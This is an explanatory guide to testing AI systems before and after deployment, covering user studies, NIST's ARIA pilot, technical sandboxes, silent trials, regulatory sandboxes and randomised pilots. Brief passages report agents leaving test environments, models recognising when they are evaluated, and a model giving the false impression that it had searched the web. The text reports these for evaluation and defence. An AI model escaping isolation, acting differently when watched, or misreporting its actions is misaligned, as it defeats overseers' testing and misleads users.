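This happens in practice too. In the Stanford University lecture *Evaluate Human-AI Interaction*, Yang quotes a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, whose main result was that, on average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in tasks where people made decisions, and results were better in tasks where they created content. An average over many experiments can't predict the result for one court, but it is a good reason to measure how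 people perform alone, how the AI performs alone and how they perform together.

Which comparison matters depends on the decision. When the first court decides whether to introduce the system, it should compare 87 with 85, its current accuracy. The clerk's review, as the court currently organises it, lowers accuracy from 90 to 87. There may still be reason to keep the review, since the law may require a signature and the six spoiled passages may matter less than the three corrected ones. In the second court, the system lowers accuracy by four points, so only a large saving of time could justify it.

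### The Oxford trial

Many people already use chatbots for medical advice without a professional to check the answer. *CARE-Bench* (2026), which presents a benchmark for medical chatbots, cites a poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 32 per cent of US adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these users, 41 per cent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a healthcare provider.

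Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how well people use language models for medical advice. They gave 1,298 members of the British public medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that used whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

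| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. The trial therefore includes all three comparisons, though the "person alone" had a search engine. That is the right baseline, because few people without a chatbot would diagnose themselves from memory.

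In the breakdown by Raman and colleagues, the models named the right condition in 64 per cent of the actual conversations, so at least 47 per cent of the people whose chatbot had named it left it out of their answer. A large part of the loss therefore came from people who didn't use a correct answer, whereas public debate is mostly about people who believe a chatbot's mistakes. They may not have recognised the correct answer among several suggestions, or may not have believed it.

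All three models date from spring 2024, and current ones are much stronger. More medical knowledge alone would not help much with naming the condition, because the old models nearly always named it correctly when they had all the facts. To do better, a newer model would have to ask better questions and make its main conclusion harder to miss. The choice of care left more room for improvement, since the models alone were right only 56 per cent of the time.

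Newer systems still have trouble with the start of the conversation. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026 on four invented patients whose first messages were vague. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model's first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. One patient described a sore leg ("maybe pulled it"), and all three models began with treatment for a muscle strain. The patient's later messages mentioned a swollen calf after a long ride and hormonal contraception, which are warning signs of a blood clot.

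Hua and colleagues also cite an evaluation of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026). The product recommended care within 24 to 48 hours for more than half of the cases that belonged in an emergency department. When the patient's family or friends played down the symptoms, its advice on borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. Neither study repeats the Oxford comparison of people with and without a chatbot, so a deployer can't tell from them whether the 34 per cent figure applies to a current model or whether the gap has closed.

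### NIST's ARIA pilot

The NIST pilot in which testers and annotators rated the same applications differently was the first run of a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Five organisations submitted the seven applications, according to the pilot's report by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. All were chatbots, and each took on one or more of three harmless tasks that stood in for serious ones. In TV Spoilers, the chatbot had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, which represented protecting private or dangerous information. In Meal Planner, it had to respect a person's diet, and in Pathfinder it had to give accurate travel information.

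NIST tested the applications at three levels. It first ran fixed sets of prompts. Then 51 red teamers tried to make the chatbots break their rules. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), an account of the exercise, describes an open call in autumn 2024 for AI researchers, security specialists, lawyers and others. Finally, 19 field testers used the chatbots as ordinary people might. They chatted until they felt they had the information they needed, then filled in a questionnaire. Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations across 508 dialogues.

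The detailed results in the report by NIST (2025) explain much of the disagreement. For one TV Spoilers application, the field testers' risk score was 5.00 out of 10 and the annotators' was 3.58. The testers' figure comes from five questions, here with the risk score for each:

| What the field testers judged | Risk score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 5.00 |
| Completeness | 5.00 |
| Satisfaction | 5.00 |
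| Accuracy | 1.67 |
| Whether it revealed spoilers | 0.00 |

The testers found the chatbot mediocre but did not report the failure the task was about. The score counts an unhelpful answer as a risk, so a cautious chatbot that reveals no information can look dangerous. The annotators answered other questions, including whether the chatbot had broken its rules.

The two groups' scores also seem to be calculated differently, since the testers' 5.00 equals the median of their five items and the annotators' 3.58 equals the mean of their seven. If both scores were means, the testers' would be 3.33, slightly below the annotators'. Most of this gap therefore comes from the scoring method. For the Pathfinder application that annotators rated riskier than red teamers did, the red teamers' score is based on only two items: how many of their attacks succeeded and how relevant the answers were.

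Annotators also have limits, and in 111 of their 964 risk assessments they couldn't determine whether the chatbot had broken a rule. NIST matched the questions to the quality it wanted to measure only after the testing, and it now plans to align the testers' and annotators' questions while it designs the test. A deployer should do the same and give each question to the people who can answer it. Testers know whether they found what they wanted, but a traveller who believes in a fictitious train won't report false information, so someone with a timetable has to check whether the train exists.

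For the same reason, ARIA's field test measures satisfaction and stated trust more than performance. Testers answered a questionnaire about whether they could rely on the application and whether they would cook the meal or take the trip. To measure performance, NIST could have counted how many testers ended up with a working route and compared them with people who planned the trip without a chatbot.

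The pilot makes a good case for using more than one kind of test. NIST's report examines three applications in detail, and each received its highest risk score from a different level of testing: red teaming for Pathfinder, field testing for TV Spoilers and fixed prompts for Meal Planner. Meal Planner scored 6.30 with fixed prompts but only 2.80 in field testing. The prompts included a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a request for hamburgers "the more raw, the better", and few of the 19 ordinary testers are likely to have made requests this difficult. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for organisations planning similar evaluations.

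### Simulated users

Testing with real users is slow and expensive, so some evaluators have a language model play the user. This can work better than a script, as Hua and colleagues show. In their scripted conversations, the patient reveals the decisive facts on schedule even if the chatbot never asks. They therefore reran two of their cases with a model that played the patient and answered only the questions the chatbot asked.

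Tests without people are also good for trying out a fix. When Hua and colleagues added an instruction to ask the most urgent questions first, the number of scripted conversations that opened with self-care advice fell from 9 of 12 to none. The number with a summary that the patient could read to a clinician rose from none to 10. Some of that improvement follows from the design, because the conversations were scored on the same four things that the instruction called for. Even with the instruction, the models didn't reliably uncover the decisive facts. In one case, a vomiting patient had skipped insulin, but only one of the three models asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply.

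Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients, but the results did not predict the failures they saw with real participants. One likely reason is that a simulated patient reads every word. Hua and colleagues give an example in which ChatGPT asked a vomiting patient about existing medical conditions only at the end of a long reply, after advice on fluids and bland food. A person who feels very ill may close the chat before reaching that question. Schwartz and Waters object that scripted agents remove real human variability and miss effects that build up over time, such as growing reliance on the system.

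Schwartz and Waters propose instead that large panels of people do set tasks online and describe how they used, repurposed or abandoned the tool. The panels could explore serious risks safely by doing harmless stand-in tasks. This would be cheaper for each organisation than building its own test, but Schwartz and Waters are still developing the service, and the panels would not be made up of the court's clerks.

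A simulated user is therefore useful for finding faults in the system before people test it. It can't show whether people will notice an error or act on good advice, which is the purpose of a user-centred test. A deployer who wants to use simulation for later versions should first test one version with both simulated and real users. If both groups fail on the same tasks, simulation can replace some of the repeat tests, though the comparison should be repeated after a major change.

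### Engagement and effects on users

Court clerks have to use whatever software the court buys, but farmers and patients can stop using a product at any time. When use is voluntary, evaluators also need to know whether people come back and whether they do anything differently as a result. These questions are the second and third levels of the Center for Global Development's playbook. Organisations using the playbook had asked to see how their peers applied it, and in December 2026 the Center's *How Five Organizations Evaluate Their AI Tools* introduced a set of case studies in response.

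The Center's earlier account of the farming service FarmerChat shows how much the choice of method matters. Digital Green, which runs the service, tracks where people drop out and tests one change at a time. When a telephone company waived data charges for FarmerChat, queries rose by 31 per cent. Cost had probably kept poorer farmers away, but other things may have changed in the same period. Some of the extra queries may also have come from people asking again because their first answer was no use. Waiving the charges for a random selection of customers would have shown whether the waiver caused the rise, and reading a sample of the queries would have shown whether people were asking again after a poor answer.

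Women made up only 35 per cent of users, and usage data couldn't explain why, because people who never install an app leave no data. Interviews pointed to low trust in a male-dominated sector. According to the Center for Global Development, redesigning the product to look credible and relevant to women increased adoption more than spending more on recruitment did. Women in Kenya who used the service were especially likely to say they would recommend it, but their ratings can't show what would persuade women who don't use it.

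## Sandboxes: testing in an isolated or supervised setting

After its user tests, the court knows how clerks handle the software on old recordings, but not how the software works with the court's filing system or on current hearings. The court can test both next without putting real cases at risk. Such tests are often called sandboxes, a word people use for three different things.

A technical sandbox is an isolated computing environment where the system works on copied or invented cases. In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the system receives live inputs but staff never see its outputs. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator supervises a time-limited test and sometimes relaxes rules for it. When a vendor advertises that its product went through a sandbox, a buyer should ask which kind, because they produce very different evidence.

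| | Technical sandbox | Silent trial | Regulatory sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Copied, historical or invented cases | Live cases as they arrive | Anything from invented scenarios to real customers, depending on the scheme |
| What testers record | Outputs, actions and the final state of the copied records | Hidden outputs, staff decisions and later outcomes | The results named in the test plan, and lessons about the rules |
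| Who is exposed | Nobody, if the isolation holds and the data stay private | People whose data the system processes, though staff handle their cases as usual | Nobody in a workshop, but customers or patients in a live test |
| What ends the test | The last planned case, or a breach of isolation | A preset number of cases with known outcomes | A date or a final report |

### Isolated technical environments

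Suppose the court also considers using an AI agent that files each signed transcript and emails it to the parties. On the live system, one mistake could send a sealed record to the wrong person. In a technical sandbox, the agent gets a copy of the case database and a simulated mail server that stores messages without delivering them. After each run, testers compare the database and the stored messages with what they should contain. This catches an agent that reports a filing it never made. Testers can also make the simulated tools fail, for example by cutting the connection halfway through a filing to see whether the agent files the transcript twice.

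Between runs, the testers have to restore the copy to its starting state. Otherwise the second run begins with the transcript already in the file, and the results of the two runs aren't comparable. For historical cases, the copy should also show the records as they stood on the day of the hearing, because the agent could find the answers in later corrections.

Copied records are as sensitive as the originals. Two of the privacy risks that Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, lists apply directly to a sandbox. Logs may keep confidential prompts and outputs for longer than the organisation allows, and calls to an outside model may break rules on consent or on where data may go. As with the benchmark, the contract with the vendor has to cover test data, and the court also needs a deletion date for the logs. (Colorado's benefits department used a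 secure environment for the trial of its assistant.)

Invented cases avoid the privacy problem but may differ from the real work. TORTUS AI, whose software turns medical consultations into clinical notes, describes such a difference in the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) from the MHRA, the UK's medicines regulator. The company had 493 simulated consultations, many of them performed by actors, doctors or medical students. Infections dominated this set, whereas cardiovascular conditions were the most common subject in a week of real use. The recordings also lacked the interruptions, background noise and overlapping speech of a real clinic. Originally, 152 of the consultations had only a transcript, so the company couldn't test its whole process, from sound to note, on the full set.

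### Isolation as a requirement

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and reached outside systems. A technical sandbox therefore exposes nobody to risk only if its isolation works, and testers have to check that it does. Before an agent goes in, someone should try to reach the internet, the office network and the live database from inside the sandbox, and every attempt should fail.

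The most useful precautions are ordinary ones in computer security. The sandbox should block all outgoing connections except those the test needs. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the connection to them has to stay open, but it should carry only calls to the model. The agent should have test accounts that don't work anywhere else, to limit the damage if it gets out. The logs should be kept on a machine that the agent can't alter, and a named person should be able to stop the run at any time. A breach should end the test even if the agent completed its task, because the testers no longer know what else it did.

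How much isolation a deployer needs depends on what the system can do. An agent that writes and runs code has many more ways to act on another computer than speech recognition software that only returns text. A more capable agent may find a gap in the sandbox that its predecessor missed, so the deployer needs to check the sandbox again when the vendor replaces the model. Isolation also conflicts with realism, since each extra tool makes the test more like real work but opens another possible way out.

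### Silent trials

In a silent trial at the court, the software would transcribe every hearing as it takes place, while clerks produced the official record as before without seeing the software's draft. Where the two differed, someone who knows the law would listen to the audio and decide which is right, without knowing which version came from the software. If the court treated the clerk's version as correct, it would count an error against the software each time the clerk misheard something and the software didn't. The court should also check a sample of passages on which the two agree, because both may have made the same mistake.

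The trial should run until enough of the important cases have come in. For example, if one hearing in twenty uses an interpreter, the court would need about 800 hearings to collect 40 interpreted ones.

In other kinds of work, later events show whether a model's predictions were right. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a test at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, of a model that predicted on admission how long heart patients would stay. The hospital stored the predictions for 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024 where clinicians could not see them, then compared them with the actual lengths of stay. If clinicians had seen a prediction of four days, they might have planned to discharge the patient on the fourth day and so made the prediction come true.

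Staff decisions are a weaker standard of comparison than outcomes. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* compares a model's choices with clinicians' choices for 493 hospital admissions. The model's choices agreed with prescribing rules the researchers had fixed beforehand more often than the clinicians' did. According to the paper, this isn't evidence of better or safer care, since nobody measured what would have happened to patients on the model's drugs. The paper calls the study "shadow-mode", but the cases were historical, so it could not reveal problems with live data.

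Those problems are a major reason to run a silent trial. *DEPLOYR*, a paper on connecting models to hospital records, points out that a silent trial checks whether the data connections work in the system where the model will run. The trial can also expose a mistake in how developers chose earlier test cases. If they left out patients whose records later turned out to be unsuitable, they used information that nobody has at the moment of prediction, when the live model has to handle those patients too.

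### The hospital model that flagged every kidney

The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto had a model that predicted from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney would need surgery. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) ran it on new patients from August to December 2020 without telling the clinical team its predictions, and report the results in *The silent trial*.

Their main measure was the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen kidney that needs surgery a higher score than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The model's AUROC had been 0.90 on held-out cases from the original data, but it was 0.50 on 523 kidney examinations in the silent trial. At the team's chosen threshold, the model flagged every kidney in the trial as needing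 surgery.

The team first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the blockage on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised the score only to 0.51. The main cause was the image format. The original images were JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs. When the team converted the new images to JPEG, the score rose to 0.85.

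The team had found this fix by experimenting on the silent-trial data, so the 0.85 was no longer an independent result. Kwong and colleagues retrained the model on the old and new data together and ran a second silent trial, in which it scored 0.91. It caught 97 per cent of the kidneys that needed surgery and correctly cleared 54 per cent of the others. There were 75 examinations of kidneys that needed surgery and 636 of kidneys that did not, so the model made about 73 correct flags and 290 false ones. Of the roughly 345 kidneys it cleared, only about two needed surgery. The model is therefore much better at identifying who can avoid further tests than who needs an operation.

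Two features of the data limit that conclusion. The 75 examinations came from only 28 children, so the 97 per cent is less certain than it looks, for the same reason that passages from one hearing carry less information than passages from many. The surgeons' decision to operate also served as the correct answer. If they operated on some children unnecessarily, the model's agreement with them was still counted as correct.

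Even so, the trial prevented a bad launch. No benchmark on the original files would have revealed the fault, and in live use the model would have recommended surgery for every child. The trial also showed that a prediction took less than a minute. A questionnaire found that families didn't understand how the hospital would use the model, which influenced the design of the model's screen.

### How hospitals run silent trials

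Hospitals have not settled on one method or name for these trials. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, list "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as alternative names. A review by Tikhomirov and colleagues found wide variation in how teams conduct the trials and what they measure. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), some teams used measures with no clinical value, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinic. There were no formal guidelines. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a later review, describes silent trials as a useful step between testing on historical data and live use, but one that still lacks a standard method.

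Melissa McCradden, who worked on both the Toronto trial and the Adelaide review, wants silent trials to become mandatory for AI tools in medicine, and leads a project that is writing guidance for such trials. The Toronto case strongly supports her position for tools that predict an outcome or read an image. But a rule that only required "a silent trial" would achieve little as long as teams can choose measures that don't matter.

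The guidance could start with requirements that already exist in some places. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says that outputs must stay out of the medical record, and it calls for checks on different groups of patients and tests with difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants. It also notes that US studies still need an ethics review, usually a faster one. Hospitals should decide beforehand what to do if a hidden output suggests that a patient is in immediate danger. Someone may have to reveal the output, and the trial should then count that case separately.

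A silent trial can't show whether people would notice the output, believe it or act on it. Finding that out requires user tests before the trial and a pilot after it.

### Regulatory sandboxes

Some regulators offer a supervised setting for tests, and some also relax a rule while the tests run. Utah, for example, has allowed an AI system to renew prescriptions under supervision.

The European Union's AI Act provides for two kinds of supervised test. In the first, a regulatory sandbox, an authority and a provider (the company that develops the system) agree on a plan, and the provider develops and tests the system for a limited time before selling it. The authority then writes an exit report, which the provider can use to help show that it complies with the Act. A provider that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is protected from administrative fines but remains liable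 for damage to other people. As adopted in 2024, the Act gave each member state until 2 August 2026 to have at least one sandbox in operation. The European Commission proposed changes to the Act's timetable in November 2025, so a company should check the current deadline.

The Act also allows providers to test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. The provider needs approval for its test plan and, with some exceptions, participants' informed consent. The test may last up to six months and can be extended by up to six more. The provider must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions and decisions, which is easier when the system ranks job applications than when its advice leads to surgery.

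The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes the second round of its sandbox for medical devices, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026. The regulator received 51 applications, three-quarters of them from small or very small companies, and chose seven products. Only three went through technical tests. For the other four, "simulation" meant a workshop in which experts discussed invented scenarios. Even the "real-world" tests kept outputs away from patient care, so they were closer to silent trials than to pilots.

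The workshops were useful for questions about rules. In one, participants discussed a weight-loss service by the company Numan and had to say when a wellness product becomes a medical device. They gave weight to disclaimers and wording when they considered the question in the abstract, but judged concrete examples by what the product did. General diet advice seemed acceptable to them, while explaining one patient's blood results seemed like medicine.

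The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, offers testing that is closer to actual use. In its AI Live Testing scheme, firms test AI applications in live markets with help from the regulator and Advai, a company that specialises in AI testing. The FCA says a separate "Supercharged Sandbox" is for firms that are still experimenting. Before the scheme began, the regulator consulted on its plan and received 67 responses (FCA, 2025).

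Seven firms took part in the first group, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The FCA (2026) then chose eight for the second, including Barclays, Experian and UBS. Their applications include investment support, explanations of credit scores, detection of money laundering and agents that make payments. The second group began testing in April 2026 and is due to finish by the end of the year. The FCA plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, so the results are not yet well documented.

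Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox offers no general exemption from the law, so it mainly provides experience in how to test. It grew out of a 2025 pilot in which the AI Verify Foundation and the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. The participants found that suitable test data rarely existed at the start, and that testers often had to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. They also found that language models could help with scoring, but only with careful human checks. Singapore turned the pilot into a continuing sandbox in July 2025.

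### Promotion or evidence

Critics of regulatory sandboxes suspect that companies join them for the publicity and that regulators run them to look friendly to innovation. The British schemes partly support this suspicion. The MHRA's report presents the Airlock as part of a national plan for growth and faster access to technology. The participating companies ran the technical tests and wrote the case studies, and the MHRA states that these don't represent its policy. Woodnewton, the research agency that evaluated the second round, reported high satisfaction among participants, but this is weak evidence that the products are safe. It also found that people wanted clearer guidance and a change in policy, and that the scheme's long-term credibility would depend on its effect on regulation.

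That effect is hard to establish so far. The MHRA recommended rules for "predetermined change control plans", which let a manufacturer make updates agreed in advance without a full new assessment. Draft regulations with such rules appeared while the MHRA was writing its report, but it doesn't attribute them to the Airlock. The draft rules also exclude the lowest-risk class of device, which is the class TORTUS gives its own software. The Airlock shared its findings with the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which published recommendations in September. These include stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, according to *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*. The government had not yet responded at that point. The clearest direct result is three more years of funding for the Airlock from April 2026.

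But a purely promotional scheme would be unlikely to have published the TORTUS results, which show that one of the company's two safeguards made no significant difference in real use. The criticism is strongest when a company treats participation as a mark of quality. A place in the Airlock or Live Testing does not mean that a product has passed any test. A deployer should ask the vendor for the test plan, the version tested and the full results, and give no weight to participation alone.

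### Artificial conditions

TORTUS tested the same safeguards on simulated and real consultations, so its results show how misleading a simulated test can be. The software is supposed to document a consultation without influencing clinical decisions, but it may influence them if it invents a symptom or adds advice the doctor never gave. The company counted a note as out of scope if any unsupported passage in it could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision.

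One safeguard, called the Shell, looks for invented content in the finished note and removes it. The other, the Context Guardrail, screens any extra text that the clinician types in, to block instructions that would push the software beyond its role. In the simulated test, the company deliberately added such text to every consultation. The shares of notes that were out of scope were as follows:

| Safeguards in use | Simulated consultations | Real consultations |
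|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The Shell worked in both settings. The Context Guardrail helped in the simulation, but the company's statistical analysis found no significant effect on real consultations. Clinicians had typed extra text in only 15 per cent of those consultations, and they rarely tried to manipulate the software. Since the guardrail had nothing to act on in the other 85 per cent, much of the apparent fall from 39 to 30 per cent is probably variation between runs.

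The simulation was harsher than real life in one respect and easier in another. With both safeguards on, about 0.2 per cent of the content in the simulated notes had no support in the consultation, compared with 1.1 per cent in the real ones. A company relying only on the simulation would have overestimated the value of one safeguard and underestimated the remaining errors by a factor of about five. The MHRA's expert committee similarly concluded that manufacturers may prepare for rare attacks and miss the ordinary variety of real use.

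Artificial tests also change how people behave. As in the user tests, a deployer can reproduce the normal workload but not the consequences of a mistake. A clerk working on a copied case knows that no judge is waiting for the transcript and that no one will go to prison because of a missed "not". Some people will check less carefully because nothing depends on the result, and others more carefully because someone is watching.

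### Models that recognise a test

The model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. NIST's report on monitoring gave this as a reason to keep measuring after launch. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish test material from records of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, achieved an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Later models may be better at it.

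A model's ability to recognise tests weakens the inference from good behaviour in a sandbox to good behaviour in use, particularly for safety tests, although it doesn't prove that the model behaves differently when tested. If an agent recognises a test and refuses to open a sealed file, the court learns little about what the agent will do in everyday use. The problem matters most for agents that can choose between actions, and hardly arises for software that only converts speech to text.

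Sandboxes often contain obvious clues that they are tests, such as a defendant called John Doe, a database with six tidy records or an email that is clearly a trap. Testers can remove these clues by copying the volume, disorder and routine activity of the real system. They can't be sure they have removed every clue, so it is worth starting with real material.

### Replaying real traffic

Testers can replay traffic by running a new version of the system on inputs from actual use, without showing the new outputs to users. These inputs vary in ordinary ways that invented cases do not, and they give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. Unlike a basic silent trial, a replay can also test several versions on the same case.

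The real consultations in the TORTUS study were a test of this kind. The company ran each one through its software with every combination of the two safeguards, so differences between patients couldn't explain the results. It didn't store or view the clinical data, which protected patients but meant that no one could check the real notes by hand. A language model classified passages as out of scope, a method that isn't sufficient on its own, according to the MHRA's report. The Shell's effect is too large to be an artefact of the scoring, but the exact figure of 39 per cent is less certain.

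OpenAI used replayed conversations to look for misconduct in its own models. It reported in December 2025 that the models had more trouble telling these conversations from real use than they did with conventional tests. Before GPT-5.1 was released, the method also revealed that the model used a web tool as a calculator while giving the impression that it had searched the web. Testers would probably not have written a scenario for this fault, because nobody had thought of it.

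Replaying recorded traffic works best for testing a single response. In a longer conversation, the user's second message was a reply to the old system's first answer and may make no sense after the new one. The same problem arises when agents use tools. If the new version requests a file that the old version never opened, the record contains no result for that request, and the testers have to simulate one. Testers also need permission to reuse the data, and a deployer with a new service has no traffic to replay.

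## Pilots with a comparison group

In a pilot, unlike in a silent trial, staff see the system's output and use it on real work or a close copy. A pilot can therefore show whether the system improves their results, if it includes a comparison group to indicate what the results would have been without the system.

### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

Suppose the court's clerks needed 40 minutes per hearing in spring and 36 minutes in autumn, after they got the transcription software. The software may not have saved those four minutes. Hearings may have been shorter in autumn, and clerks who were new in spring had six months' more practice. If the court bought the software because spring had been unusually slow, times would probably have improved anyway, since extreme periods tend to be followed by more ordinary ones (regression to the mean). The clerks also knew that someone was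 timing them, and people often work differently when they know they're being watched (the Hawthorne effect). If clerks without the software were also timed that autumn and took 37 minutes, the software saved about one minute.

The comparison group has to resemble the group with the software. If the court gives the software to volunteers, it may get the faster clerks, or the ones who like new tools. Evaluators can adjust for age, grade and experience, but not for qualities they never recorded. Random assignment balances both recorded and unrecorded qualities on average. To preserve that balance, evaluators must compare everyone assigned to the software with everyone assigned to work without it. If they leave out clerks who gave up on the software, they compare only the clerks it suited with a group that also includes clerks it would not have suited.

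### What to randomise

Chance can decide which cases, people, weeks or sites get the system:

| What chance assigns | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Each clerk works both ways on similar hearings | Habits learned with the software may affect the other cases |
| People | It matches the way organisations hand out licences | Clerks differ in speed and skill, and may share the software |
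| Weeks | Each clerk works both ways without switching several times a day | One week's hearings may be harder than the next week's |
| Sites | Everyone in a building works the same way | Few organisations have enough sites |

If every site will get the system eventually, chance can at least decide the order.

In a crossover design, each person works with the system for one period and without it for another, so a slow clerk affects both sides of the comparison equally. A clustered design randomly assigns whole groups of cases together, such as all the hearings one clerk handles. This is better when what people learn from the system would carry over into their work without it, but it needs more cases.

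A non-inferiority design tests whether results with the system are at most slightly worse than before. The deployer sets the largest loss it would accept, and the system passes only if the whole confidence interval excludes a loss that large. The court might accept a small loss of accuracy in return for a large saving of time. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, because a very small trial will rarely find one even if the software does real damage. If 90 per cent of passages are right both with and without the software, a trial needs about 3,500 independent passages in each group for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a loss of 2 percentage points. For a limit of 5 points, about 565 in each group are enough.

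### How many cases a pilot needs

Suppose the court wants to detect a saving of 2 minutes per hearing, and the times vary with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. It wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the saving if it exists (the power of the trial) and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the software makes no difference. With σ for the standard deviation and d for the saving, the number of cases needed in each arm, meaning each of the two groups, is

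n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d² = 2 × 7.84 × 100 / 4 = 392.

A saving half as large would take four times as many cases.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent. If the court randomly assigns clerks to the arms and each clerk handles 20 cases, the times for one clerk's cases will resemble each other. With a correlation of 0.05 between them, the factor that corrected for passages from the same hearing is 1 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.95, so the court needs about 764 cases, or 39 clerks, per arm.

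A court with 15 clerks can't make up for this by adding cases. At a correlation of 0.05, one clerk's cases never carry more information than 20 independent cases, so seven clerks in an arm provide the equivalent of at most 140. A crossover design solves the problem if the software helps all clerks about equally and habits don't carry over from one condition to the other. Differences between clerks then cancel out, and the number needed falls to about 372 per arm, or 25 hearings with the software and 25 without for each of the 15 clerks.

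### The Colorado unemployment trial

Colorado's benefits department used a crossover design for a similar reason. Its staff differed so much that comparing separate groups would have required far more of them. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial in full. It involved unemployment insurance adjudicators, the officials who decide whether a person who has left a job qualifies for benefits. When the worker's and employer's accounts conflict or leave gaps, the adjudicator sends further questions to one or both parties. The AI tool suggested topics to follow up and then drafted questions on the topics the adjudicator chose. The adjudicator could edit, delete or add questions.

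Eight adjudicators were randomly assigned to start with or without the tool, then alternated weekly, handling about ten claims a week. The 200 claims were old ones from people who had quit, and none of the adjudicators had handled them before. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. This produced 788 drafts, slightly fewer than planned because one adjudicator was promoted during the trial.

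Six members of the department's quality assurance team and senior management then made 1,598 pairwise comparisons of drafts for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them. They compared the two kinds of draft from the trial, the questions the department had originally sent, and the model's unedited drafts.

All eight adjudicators found the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. Half thought it saved them time, but it reduced drafting time by an average of only four seconds, a difference well within chance (p = 0.8, meaning that a tool with no effect would produce a gap at least this large about 80 per cent of the time). Adjudicators dealt with some easy claims faster, but they spent the time they gained on editing drafts for harder ones. They asked slightly more questions with the tool, 4.3 on average compared with 3.8 without it. Across 750 comparisons,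 the reviewers had no clear preference between drafts written with and without the tool.

The historical comparison was much more favourable to the model. Reviewers preferred its unedited drafts to the original questions in 54 per cent of 90 comparisons, and the original questions in 31 per cent. The difference falls short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.1), so the paper's statement that the model "significantly outperformed" the original questions is too strong. But adjudicators working without the tool also beat the original questions, by 56 per cent to 26, so those questions were too low a baseline.

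Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations for this gap between the trial and the past:

- The eight adjudicators may have been more expert than average, since interest, availability and their managers' choices determined who took part.
- The conditions were better than usual. Nobody had a backlog to clear, and the trial's software showed all the relevant information in one place.
- Taking part in a trial may itself have made them more careful, which would be a Hawthorne effect.

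The results fit all three. The department could test the first by comparing the eight adjudicators' earlier questions with their colleagues', and the second by running the same trial on the live queue during a backlog. The second test matters because the paper concludes that the tool would probably improve quality in practice, especially when many new staff are coping with a surge of claims. This is plausible, but no adjudicator in the trial worked under those conditions.

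Part of the case that the tool helps newer staff rests on two adjudicators who said it often helped them find new topics. Reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with the tool (p < 0.001, from 96 comparisons), and with it they caught up with the other adjudicators, whose unaided work had been better. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the tool may therefore make decisions more consistent and help less experienced adjudicators. However, they formed the subgroup from answers people gave after using the tool, not from years of experience. The small p-value applies only to these two people's drafts, and more comparisons of those drafts can't show how a third adjudicator would respond. The result is a good reason to run a trial with new recruits.

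The sample of eight people also limits the main result, but a saving of several minutes per claim still looks unlikely for this group. Judging by the p-value for time, the 95 per cent interval extends less than a minute either side of the four-second difference, though that is probably too narrow for so small a sample. The trial doesn't show how the tool would affect adjudicators elsewhere. It also doesn't show whether better questions lead to faster or more accurate decisions, because nobody sent the new questions to anyone. The model was small because the claims data had to stay on the department's own servers, and a current model might do better under the same restriction.

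The trial found no time saving when adjudicators drafted questions, and it didn't measure how long decisions took. This result became less clear as others retold it. *Colorado Puts AI to the Test for Unemployment Claims*, an article by Arnold Ventures, one of the funders, refers to a tool that "speeds up unemployment decisions" and reports that the project won a national award.

### A chatbot for caseworkers

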